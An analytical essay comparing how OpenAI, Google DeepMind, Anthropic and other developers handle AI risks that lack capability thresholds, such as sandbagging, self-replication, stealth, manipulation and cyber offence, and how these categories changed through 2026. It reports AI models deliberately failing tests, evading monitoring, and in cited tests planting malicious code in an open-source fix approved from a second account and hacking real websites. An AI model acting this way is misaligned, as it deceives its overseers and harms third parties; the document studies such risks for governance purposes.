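Developers have set thresholds for other risks whose harm is indirect. Google's TCL for stealth and situational awareness covers a model's ability to get around oversight. OpenAI sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, which is also largely an indirect risk. It says that at the Critical level, new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for its current oversight to identify and mitigate them. It is hard to see why developers could not also set a threshold for a model's ability to deceive its overseers.

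A stronger explanation is that sandbagging depends partly on inclination. OpenAI's definition covers both "ability and propensity", and a model may be able to fail tests on purpose without ever doing so. A capability threshold cannot distinguish such a model from one that does fail them on purpose. Google bases its stealth threshold on ability and considers the model's tendencies later, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI could do the same for sandbagging.

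### Classified knowledge about nuclear weapons

OpenAI says it sets no nuclear threshold because nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". Basic design information is public, but much of the expertise needed to make a working weapon is secret. A builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Meanwhile, OpenAI builds safeguards against high-risk questions about weapons, tests how well its models refuse to answer them, and plans to work with US national security officials on assessing the risk.

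Secrecy explains why OpenAI cannot design or publish a full set of tests, but it does not rule out a public commitment. The company has already described the dangerous capability in public. Without revealing anything about the tests, it could promise to add safeguards if government testers with security clearance reported that a model had this capability. OpenAI already lists a similar response, heightening safeguards in consultation with US officials, but only as a possibility.

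Other companies face the same secrecy, but in 2025 Anthropic placed nuclear and radiological weapons under the same thresholds as chemical and biological ones, and Google still does so. These thresholds may achieve less than they appear to, since a company can write a broad threshold and then test mainly for biology. OpenAI does something similar for chemical weapons, using biological tests as indicators for its whole biological and chemical category. Chemistry and biology are perhaps similar enough for that to work, but a biology test would reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a nuclear bomb.

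The secrecy argument is weakest for radiological weapons. A device that scatters radioactive material does not need a secret warhead design, and OpenAI calls radiological weapons a "related but distinct" risk. For nuclear weapons, the physical barriers are arguably a better reason than secrecy for setting no threshold, since a model's advice may change very little if a would-be builder cannot get fissile material. If that is the reason, OpenAI should argue that the harm is implausible and publish the argument so that others can check it.

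### Defensive uses and cyber thresholds

For cyber operations, Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for example "because of the potential use of similar capabilities for defensive purposes". A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. Anthropic therefore chose to keep assessing the risk "instead of prespecifying" a threshold and safeguards. By the same reasoning, it required stronger protections for CBRN weapons partly because it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". This is the most coherent of the five reasons because it gives a principle for treating the two domains differently.

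*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains in more detail why cyber thresholds are hard to set. Attack and defence keep changing, so an advanced capability today may become routine defensive practice later. Several thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help for attackers, but companies have not agreed on how much help that is. There is also little agreement on what counts as a well-protected target. Most thresholds concern attackers with little skill, although skilled and well-funded groups could do the greatest harm. It is unclear, too, how to compare a lot of help for one attacker with a little help for very many.

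The tests also have limitations. Capture-the-flag exercises give a model security puzzles in an isolated environment, but the model may succeed because its training data contained the solutions. Simulated networks are more realistic but may lack defenders. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence because a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has reached a threshold. It says the right combination is still unclear.

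Even so, most of the companies in the Forum's comparison had written a cyber threshold by January 2026. These were Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum also lists a threshold for Anthropic, but that entry is only the description of cyber operations from the policy in which Anthropic declined to set one.

Some of these companies also take better defences into account when setting thresholds or safeguards. Google expects automated cyber-defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen model, and cites this as a reason not to recommend a higher level of security for its cyber CCL. One of Meta's thresholds covers models that can find and reliably exploit critical, previously unknown flaws in popular, secure software before defenders can find and patch them, so a model does not reach it if defenders keep up. Anthropic could have written a similar condition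 into its policy. The benefits to defenders are a good reason to choose a threshold carefully or require lighter safeguards, but they don't show that a threshold is impossible.

### The risk of committing too early

Several of these reasons reflect a worry that a threshold written too soon will be wrong. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) examines the arguments for and against a related tool, limits on how much risk a company may accept. AI risks are extremely hard to estimate, and it is difficult to choose any single limit for a technology with so many good and bad uses. Such limits also involve difficult value judgements and may encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates.

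In favour of risk limits, the paper argues that they could bring business conduct closer to society's concerns, help companies allocate safety resources consistently, and ensure that companies act on their estimates. They could also prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. That last argument applies equally to capability thresholds and favours setting them early, because a company that has already built a model will have a preference about what counts as dangerous.

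*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also argues that risk limits avoid locking in premature safety measures, presumably because a company can change how it stays within them. Capability thresholds can offer the same flexibility. Google sets its capability levels in advance but may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate. In 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for models that substantially help state weapons programmes but had not yet specified the higher safeguards it expected to require. Uncertainty about safeguards is therefore not a good reason to omit a capability threshold. The paper itself recommends that companies start experimenting with risk thresholds now and use them to inform capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for a strict rule.

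OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows the value and limits of writing thresholds early. Its Critical cyber level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. OpenAI did not define "many", but it still applied the level to Astra. By August, it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

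OpenAI's reasons for the rewrite included both the cyber threshold and an incident in which another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI cited this incident and Astra when it announced that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The early thresholds were incomplete, but developers can revise thresholds as they learn more, as Google DeepMind (2025) did when it sharpened the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels.

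A company that is not ready to commit could also publish a scale with no obligations attached. OpenAI's beta framework graded risks as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The 2025 version dropped the two lower grades because they had played no operational role. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that these grades were still useful for thinking about different models' capabilities. Such a scale for autonomous replication would let outsiders see whether each new OpenAI model had moved up it.

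## What developers must do about a monitored category

A developer that monitors a risk without a threshold mostly promises to study it. OpenAI sets no schedule for what it promises. Anthropic promised to test its models for cyber capability but allowed itself to do so after release. The heaviest duty is in Anthropic's current entry on misaligned systems, which requires it to publish a report every three to six months. Companies also do things their frameworks do not require. For example, Anthropic held back a model because of its cyber capability after it had removed cyberattack from its policy.

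### OpenAI's promise to study

For each Research Category, OpenAI says it will take three steps, both internally and with outside experts:

1. develop the threat models for the area further;
2. advance the science of measuring the capability, and invest in rigorous evaluations, either its own or a partner's;
3. share summaries of its findings with the public "where feasible".

None of these steps has a deadline or a minimum amount of work, and none requires OpenAI to test a particular model. A small research project would satisfy the first two. The third is weaker because OpenAI decides what is feasible. In the change log, OpenAI uses the word "commit" only for the work on threat models and measurement. It is hard to see how the company could break these promises without abandoning an area.

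OpenAI must do much more for a Tracked Category than for a Research Category. It measures the capability during each deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on releases, must also approve the threat model. Research Categories don't require that approval, so a threat model for self-replication, which is a Research Category, could stay in draft for years.

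Research Categories also don't affect which deployments the framework covers, because they have no capability thresholds. The framework applies when a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. This makes little difference for a new frontier model, which OpenAI lists as covered anyway, but it could matter for a smaller change, such as an update that lets an existing model run unattended for longer. If the update had no plausible chance of reaching a new level in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI might not have to assess it.

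OpenAI will "periodically review" the latest findings for each Research Category, but it doesn't say how often. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change to the company's practices or to the framework, and OpenAI's leadership then decides. The company keeps an internal record of the group's decisions and reasoning but need not publish it. If the group considered a threshold for self-replication and rejected it, outsiders might never learn of it.

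The whole Preparedness Framework is due for review at least once a year, so each category could be reconsidered then, but the review doesn't require anyone to decide about a particular category. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in late May 2026.

Suppose OpenAI's researchers find that a model due for release next week can rent servers, copy itself onto them and resist attempts to shut it down, without advanced hacking. The finding would go into the next periodic review, which could come after the release. The Safety Advisory Group could recommend a change, and OpenAI would probably use the group's fast-track procedure for rapidly developing risks of severe harm. But the entry for self-replication doesn't require the company to delay the release, and the group's ordinary pre-launch assessment covers the remaining risk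 only "in tracked areas".

### OpenAI's potential responses

OpenAI lists a "potential" response for each Research Category, so it could choose a different response, or none, without breaking its framework.

| Research Category | Potential response | Stated or implied condition |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Require a safeguards report on misalignment; later, decide how the category should affect safeguards for internal and external use | A model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category; the later decisions wait until the category "matures" |
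| Sandbagging | Find a way of testing that overcomes it, or use a conservative upper bound on the model's true result | OpenAI has detected or suspects sandbagging |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Convert it to a Tracked Category | None stated |
| Undermining safeguards | Require the case for the safeguards to hold up against the behaviour | A model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, and OpenAI has discovered the behaviour |
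| Nuclear and radiological | Heighten safeguards and consider further action, in consultation with the US government | None stated |

The response to sandbagging is the easiest to apply. Suppose a model scores 40% on a biology test for which OpenAI has set an indicative threshold of 60%, and testers notice that it fails questions it answers correctly in ordinary use. They could retrain or prompt the model until it stops underperforming. If that didn't work, they could estimate the highest score it might plausibly have reached, say 65%, and treat the model as one that may have reached the High level. A finding about sandbagging, a Research Category, would then change the result in biology, a Tracked Category, and the ordinary safeguards would apply.

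The responses for long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards apply only once a model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category. This condition seemed far from being met in April 2025, when OpenAI said that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Three months later, the company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, so the condition was no longer much of an obstacle.

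For OpenAI's leading models, the main obstacle is now that the responses are optional. A response to undermining safeguards also depends on OpenAI having discovered the behaviour. OpenAI has no fixed duty to run a test that could reveal it, so a company that looked less carefully for deception would have less to respond to.

The potential response for long-range autonomy also does not quite match the requirements for Tracked Categories. It would call for a safeguards report on misalignment for any model rated High in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cybersecurity is the only one of these categories where a High rating requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. For a model rated High only in biology, OpenAI therefore suggests a report in one table that it does not require in the other.

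If OpenAI did write this report, it could argue that the model has sound values, that it reliably follows instructions, that human and AI overseers would catch it, or that it lacks the access it would need. It could also argue that the model is unable to carry out such a task alone. The only evidence OpenAI suggests for this last argument is a test of long-range autonomy.

A test in a Research Category can therefore affect a release, but mainly by helping to show that a model is safe. This is a reasonable use of a good test, but it is worrying when the test is immature, because a weak test will tend to underestimate a model's autonomy. OpenAI itself says that the threat models for autonomy are immature.

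### What OpenAI must publish

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations "for each Tracked Category", its reasons for deploying the model and any other decisive information. If the model is above a High threshold, the company will also describe its safeguards. It may redact or summarise all of this where necessary, for instance to protect safety or intellectual property.

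A system card can comply with the framework without reporting results for any of the five Research Categories, because a result has to appear only if it was decisive, and a result for a capability with no threshold will seldom be decisive. OpenAI also promises to seek independent evaluations when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, but only for tracked capabilities.

OpenAI previously had more obligations to the public on two of these risks, nuclear capability and autonomy. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published two months before the new framework, covers a version of its assistant that does research on the web. At that time, OpenAI rated models in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. It could deploy a model only if every rating was Medium or below after mitigation, and could develop it further only if every rating was High or below.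 Nuclear capability and autonomy therefore counted towards ratings that could stop a release. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can leave nuclear capability, self-replication and long-range autonomy out of a system card.

OpenAI sometimes reports more than it has to. Its GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, included an update on sandbagging as a Research Category, with outside testing by METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. But because such reporting is optional, its absence could mean either that OpenAI didn't run a test or that it ran one and decided that sharing the result was not feasible.

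### Testing duties at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's duties for cyber operations were more concrete. Its 2025 policy defined the capability as significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Examples included finding chains of previously unknown software flaws, writing complex malware and organising large network intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic committed to consulting experts on how far its models could help attackers and defenders, running tests, including specialised evaluations, and documenting any "salient results" alongside its Capability Reports. In a footnote, it said it hoped to publish updates about every six months.

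This list of capabilities under investigation dates from the October 2024 policy. Anthropic (2026) mentions no change to the cyber entry in its notes on the two 2025 revisions, so the duties probably stayed much the same until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic promised to test for this monitored risk. But it said it would conduct "either pre- or post-deployment testing", so it could release a model before testing its cyber skills. Testing after release is a much weaker precaution, because the company can add restrictions but can't undo attacks that have already happened, and it may be reluctant to withdraw a product that customers depend on.

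Anthropic's policy required more for risks that had thresholds. The company had to carry out a comprehensive assessment whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way. A model met that test if there had been a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with more efficient use of it, or if six months had passed in which better methods of fine-tuning and drawing out a model's abilities could accumulate. If Anthropic could not then show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it had to strengthen its safeguards. The policy prescribed no consequence for an equally inconclusive cyber test. It asked the company only to consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, or releasing them in phases.

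The checkpoint for autonomy, another monitored category, came with firmer duties because it set a recognisable point by which Anthropic had to start further tests. The company said it would test its models for the checkpoint's level of software engineering skill. By the time a model reached that level, Anthropic would aim to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 security standard. It would also publish a progress update and begin testing for the full threshold on automated AI research and for any additional risks.

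Google DeepMind's exploratory section on misalignment, from September 2025, included an early version of the stealth TCL but no rule for accepting the risk. As a first safeguard, Google proposed automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning. It left for further research what to do about models that could reason in ways humans can't monitor. The section was more useful than an empty entry because it described what Google's staff should look for and what they might do about it.

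Anthropic had a duty to test for cyber capability but had set no level at which the results would require action. Google had described a level for stealth but had no firm duty to act if a model reached it. OpenAI had neither a level nor a firm duty for most of its Research Categories.

### Developers without a separate list

Most other companies don't have a separate list of risks they monitor without thresholds. Of the nine other developers in METR's December 2025 count, six have capability thresholds: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and G42. These six appear to attach a threshold of some kind to the main risks they list.

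NVIDIA, Naver and Cohere set no capability thresholds, so any severe risk they commit to tracking is a monitored category by default. NVIDIA names several, including cyberattack, CBRN weapons and manipulation. Naver, a South Korean internet company, names loss of control and misuse. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, focuses on harms likely in business use, such as insecure code, and barely addresses the catastrophic risks the other frameworks cover.

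| Developer | Capability thresholds? | Severe risks named without one? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic | Yes | No separate list |
| G42 | Yes, for biological threats and cyberattack | No separate list |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes, including cyberattack, CBRN weapons and manipulation |
| Naver | No | Yes, loss of control and misuse |
| Cohere | No | Few or none |

Naver shows that a developer can set a testing schedule without a threshold. It aims to evaluate its systems for loss-of-control risks every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule for self-replication without first deciding what level would be dangerous.

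Ranking these companies by the share of their listed risks that have thresholds would be a mistake, because the easiest way for a company to improve would be to list fewer risks. G42 has a threshold for every risk it lists, but it lists only two. OpenAI ranks lower because it lists five risks without thresholds, yet it has promised to study self-replication, while G42 makes no commitment on that subject in its list.

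### Anthropic's reports on misaligned systems

In the current version of Anthropic's policy, only the row on misaligned AI systems qualifies as a monitored category. Anthropic's main duty for this category is to publish regular Risk Reports, each of which must be current to within 30 days of publication.

Anthropic must report more than test results. For each threat model in the policy's table, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company has met its main procedural commitments, but not whether its conclusions are right. A missing report would therefore be easy to spot, unlike a missing review of one of OpenAI's Research Categories.

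Anthropic had begun to write such reports before this version of the policy required them. The previous policy required it to explain how it had mitigated misalignment risks once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling the threshold out had become difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A duty to report can be a sensible substitute for a threshold when it is no longer clear whether a model has crossed it, provided the duty doesn't depend on the same uncertain judgement.

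The table has no row for cyberattacks. Anthropic must cover "at a minimum" the threat models in the table, so it may cover cyberattacks but doesn't have to. Between reports, it must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment or automated research. Cyber risk is not on that list, so a large improvement in hacking skill would not by itself require an update.

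### Cyberattack in the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* in August 2026. In the first, from February, the company said it would focus on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, lists three: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The policy splits the weapons risk into known and novel weapons, which makes four. The list does not include cyberattacks, and it has no separate entries for nuclear and radiological weapons.

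*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that cyber risk has no chapter, formal rating or threshold in Anthropic's report, yet calls it the "single heaviest driver of change in the whole document". Cyber risk comes up in the report's discussions of monitoring, data retention and the security of model weights, and in its lists of incidents.

It also contributed to the most important change in Anthropic's ratings, an increase in estimated misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The main reason for the increase was a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute had run on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and other models. The institute removed the normal safeguards and deliberately gave the models internet access. It ran one challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. ai.rud.is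 reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

In the most serious case, a model tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. It hid the code inside a real bug fix and used a second account to approve the change. Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts, and it acknowledged that its formal arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low".

Raising the rating was cautious, but the rating concerns misalignment, not how much the model could help a human attacker. Even a perfectly obedient model could be very useful to criminals. Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed its threshold for automated research, and it admitted it was "less confident in this assessment" of an internal model called Model 2 than in earlier ones, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). There is no equivalent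 statement about cyber misuse for a reader to check or dispute.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also finds it "odd, even now" to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models. He understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does have a principled reason for the omission, because it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and most cyberattacks are far less serious. That reason would be more convincing if Anthropic publicly argued that its models could not contribute to the rare attack that is serious enough.

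Anthropic also treats offensive cyber capability as a high risk elsewhere in the same report. One section covers distillation, which means training another model on a developer's outputs to copy its abilities. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and improves the copy on evaluations of three high-risk skills: coding, biology and cyber-offence. Anthropic also plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because a hacking campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless.

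Anthropic did more with Mythos 5 than its policy required. According to ai.rud.is, it kept the model from general release after pre-release tests showed a large advance in offensive cyber capability. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software. The public later got Fable 5, which has the same weights but blocks a wider range of requests. In 2025, Anthropic had promised only to consider restricted access and phased releases for models like this. By the time it did both in 2026, its policy no longer mentioned the subject. thezvi expects leading developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as though it had crossed a threshold, even if it technically hasn't.

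Voluntary action of this kind can protect people as well as a required response can, but outsiders have less reason to rely on it, because Anthropic could release the next such model without restrictions and still comply with its policy. The Risk Report does create one modest obligation, because Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards as described there or report noteworthy changes. Any cyber safeguards described in August are therefore harder to drop quietly, even though no threshold required them.

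A developer may describe a monitoring system that covers little of what its models do. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all occurred in a kind of traffic that Anthropic's monitor sampled at a rate of only 0.2%. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times in an earlier evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

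Anthropic reports actual cyber misuse in a separate series. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, influence operations and fraud. The cases are the most notable it found, not a representative sample. None involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation. The series is therefore good evidence of what criminals have tried with Anthropic's less capable models, but it can't replace an assessment of what they could do with the strongest ones.

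## How domains gain, lose or never get thresholds

A developer promotes a risk domain by giving it a threshold, demotes it by taking the threshold away but keeping the domain in its framework, and removes it by dropping the domain from the framework. Since October 2024, the main frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have included a total of nine monitored categories. By early December 2026, Google DeepMind had promoted one, Anthropic had removed two, and the other six still had no threshold. Four of the nine had previously had a threshold and lost it.

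### OpenAI's split of model autonomy

OpenAI published the beta version of its framework on December 18, 2023. One of its four categories, model autonomy, combined the danger of models speeding up AI research with the quite different danger of models escaping and keeping themselves running. A model rated High if it could carry out open-ended machine-learning tasks that amounted to a significant step towards self-improvement. It rated Critical if it could survive profitably and copy itself with minimal human instruction, get its own weights past the security then in place, or do AI research fully autonomously.

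Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, separated these dangers. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories. OpenAI argued that self-improvement posed a distinct and potentially irremediable risk because AI capabilities might accelerate in hard-to-track ways. It also used different tests for self-improvement than for the other two.

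Self-replication lost more than any other domain when version 2 replaced OpenAI's beta framework. Under the beta framework, a model that could survive and replicate was rated Critical, and OpenAI could continue developing it only to make it safer or if mitigations brought the risk down to High or below. Under version 2, OpenAI's listed response to finding such a model is to convert self-replication to a Tracked Category, which would mean writing a threshold for it.

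In the beta framework, the level closest to long-range autonomy was Medium, which covered models that could reliably complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a server or finishing a freelance job. OpenAI could release a Medium model without further mitigation, so losing this level removed no restriction on releases.

OpenAI also changed the levels of some thresholds it kept. In 2023, its example of fully autonomous AI research was a model that finds and validates a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 Critical level, which requires a superhuman research agent or a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months, is probably higher. OpenAI lowered the Critical level for cybersecurity, which used to require working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects" but now requires them only in many hardened critical systems. OpenAI's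 Astra model reached this lower level in 2026.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The beta framework graded the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. A model was rated High if, for example, it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating a CBRN threat. OpenAI already considered the nuclear part less pressing, writing that such wide access would require drastic action "especially for biological and chemical risks" because the materials are easier to get. But the threshold still covered nuclear weapons, and the sample scorecard described trials comparing how well specialists, including nuclear and radiological ones, did with and without a model's help.

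In April 2025, OpenAI kept the thresholds for biology and chemistry and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories. It cited secrecy and physical barriers, which had applied just as much in December 2023, but its standard for a threshold had changed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described Tracked Categories as "established areas where we have mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", and nuclear weapons did not fit that description.

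Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeated this explanation almost word for word. The company promised to continue developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks and to consult national security officials. It may have made progress that it cannot publish, but its public reason for having no threshold did not change.

Anthropic also removed its nuclear and radiological thresholds, with less explanation. As late as March 2025, it added a CBRN threshold for state weapons programmes. The table in version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, has rows only for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's short summary of that version mentions the new roadmaps and Risk Reports but not this change.

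### Persuasion at OpenAI and manipulation at Google

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the same April 2025 revision. The beta framework had graded models' persuasiveness against that of humans. A Medium model was about as persuasive as a typical opinion article or a conversation with a random person. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent", and a Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

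Persuasion was prominent in OpenAI's beta framework. The sample scorecard listed nine possible measures of it, more than for any other category. OpenAI also used persuasion to illustrate how a threshold would work. In the example, a newly trained model reaches High, so OpenAI holds back the release until mitigations reduce the risk to Medium. OpenAI also secures the model against theft, probably including theft by foreign disinformation groups.

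OpenAI said it removed persuasion because persuasion risks do not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and because many of them need solutions at the level of whole systems or society. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the beta framework, which described a model at the Critical level as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Such a model could surely do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI may have come to doubt that anyone could build one, but it did not argue that the risk fails the test of plausibility.

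The removal drew criticism. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, who works on AI policy at the research institute RAND Europe, as saying that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach" by no longer treating persuasion as a core risk category.

OpenAI moved parts of its persuasion category into other categories. In 2023, the category included tests of deception and social engineering, such as whether a model could persuade employees to run code with a hidden flaw or copy the model's weights to a new location. In version 2, social engineering is part of long-range autonomy, and deception is part of undermining safeguards. OpenAI therefore still studies whether models might manipulate its own staff, but its framework no longer covers the manipulation of voters.

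By contrast, Google announced a CCL for harmful manipulation five months later, on September 22, 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said it built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. The previous version of Google's framework had no entry for manipulation, so this domain got a threshold without first being a monitored category. Axios pointed out the contrast with OpenAI in its report on the change.

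OpenAI and Google may disagree less about manipulation than their frameworks suggest. OpenAI asked whether persuasion risks in general were severe enough to include. Google made severity part of its threshold, so ordinary propaganda and scams fall below it. OpenAI could have done the same by keeping only its Critical level for persuasion.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI returned manipulation to its published risk policies as a monitored category without tiers. It appears in OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but is still absent from the *Preparedness Framework*.

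### Google's promotion of stealth

Google's framework first addressed misaligned models in version 2.0, released on February 4, 2025. That version introduced two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out which steps would serve a goal (Google DeepMind, 2025). The concern was deceptive alignment, defined in the framework as AI systems purposefully undermining human control.

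Level 1 had almost the same definition as the current threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reached Level 2 if Google monitored its outputs and written reasoning and still could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google proposed this monitoring for Level 1 but had no safeguard yet for Level 2.

With these levels, Google set out when each safeguard would stop being enough. Google could first argue that a model was safe because the model could not undermine control. Once the model had that ability, Google would have to show that its monitoring would catch harmful behaviour. It would test this with a control evaluation, in which testers try to get such behaviour past the monitor. Google would consider a model to be at Level 2 once the monitoring could no longer pass this evaluation.

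Google called both deceptive alignment levels CCLs, as it did its weapons and cyberattack thresholds, but it committed to less for them. If a model reached a misuse CCL, Google could make it generally available only after a governance body had approved the safety case. For deceptive alignment, Google said that automated monitoring "may be applied" and that it expected to develop a similar review process. The two levels were therefore closer to a monitored category than to a binding threshold.

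In September 2025, Flynn and colleagues described this approach as exploratory and added misalignment protocols to the CCLs for AI research. Google would now also review safety cases before large-scale internal use of such models. This gave part of the misalignment risk a binding trigger, but only for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. On April 17, 2026, version 3.1 turned stealth and situational awareness into a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), Google's lower kind of threshold. Google said the new levels would help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. The promotion took 14 months, during which the definition hardly changed.

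Google's Level 2 has no direct counterpart among the current thresholds, although the CCLs for AI research may cover some of the same models. Google thus set a threshold only for the level for which it had a safeguard. This is understandable, since a company can more easily promise a response it knows how to carry out. But a model that can evade monitoring is more dangerous, and Google could still have promised not to release one until it had found a suitable safeguard.

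### Cyber operations at Anthropic

Anthropic put cyber operations under investigation in version 2.0 of its policy, on October 15, 2024. It revised the policy twice in 2025 without giving cyber operations a threshold, though it added thresholds in other domains. Version 2.1, in March, added the CBRN threshold for state programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research into two levels. Version 2.2, in May, narrowed the kinds of insiders its security standard had to protect against.

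Version 3.0 replaced the old policy on February 24, 2026, and its table has no row for cyberattack. Anthropic does not mention adding one in its summaries of the three revisions from April and May. The company therefore stopped listing the risk after investigating it for 16 months, without setting a threshold or publishing a finding that one was unnecessary.

Anthropic used autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards from September 2023 until October 2024, when it replaced the trigger with a checkpoint for autonomous capabilities. The checkpoint ended with version 3.0 of the framework, but the row on misaligned systems still covers some of the same concern.

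Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on January 1, 2026. The framework includes a "tiered system" for evaluating models against the risks of cyber offence, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. For the first eight weeks of 2026, Anthropic had cyber tiers in this framework while its voluntary policy still listed cyber operations as a risk without a threshold.

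It is less clear what the tiers require. Anthropic's announcement says that the compliance framework explains the company's approach to mitigations, but the announcement does not define the cyber tiers or name the safeguards for each. Having tiers does not alone show that Anthropic must treat a model differently when it moves from one to the next.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves the same California law, shows how such a system can work. It has three tiers for cyber offence:

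1. The model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack.
2. It removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets.
3. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal.

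OpenAI uses these tiers when making decisions but does not attach a fixed list of safeguards to each one. It considers the tier, the safeguards already in place and the remaining risk. If it judges that risk too high, it will not deploy the model without further mitigations. If Anthropic's tiers work in the same way, they are weaker than the thresholds in its old policy, which specified a standard of protection.

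Anthropic says its voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practices should be, even where these go beyond the law or differ from it. But the policy now has no capability levels for cyberattack, although Anthropic's compliance framework does, so someone who read only the policy would wrongly conclude that Anthropic has none.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. It announced on August 18 that it would change the framework, but gave no date and did not mention the Research Categories. Two weeks later, it still assessed Astra under the April 2025 framework.

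OpenAI has since published accounts of its practices, including *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, which describes safeguards for three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI has not changed the text of the five Research Categories since April 2025.

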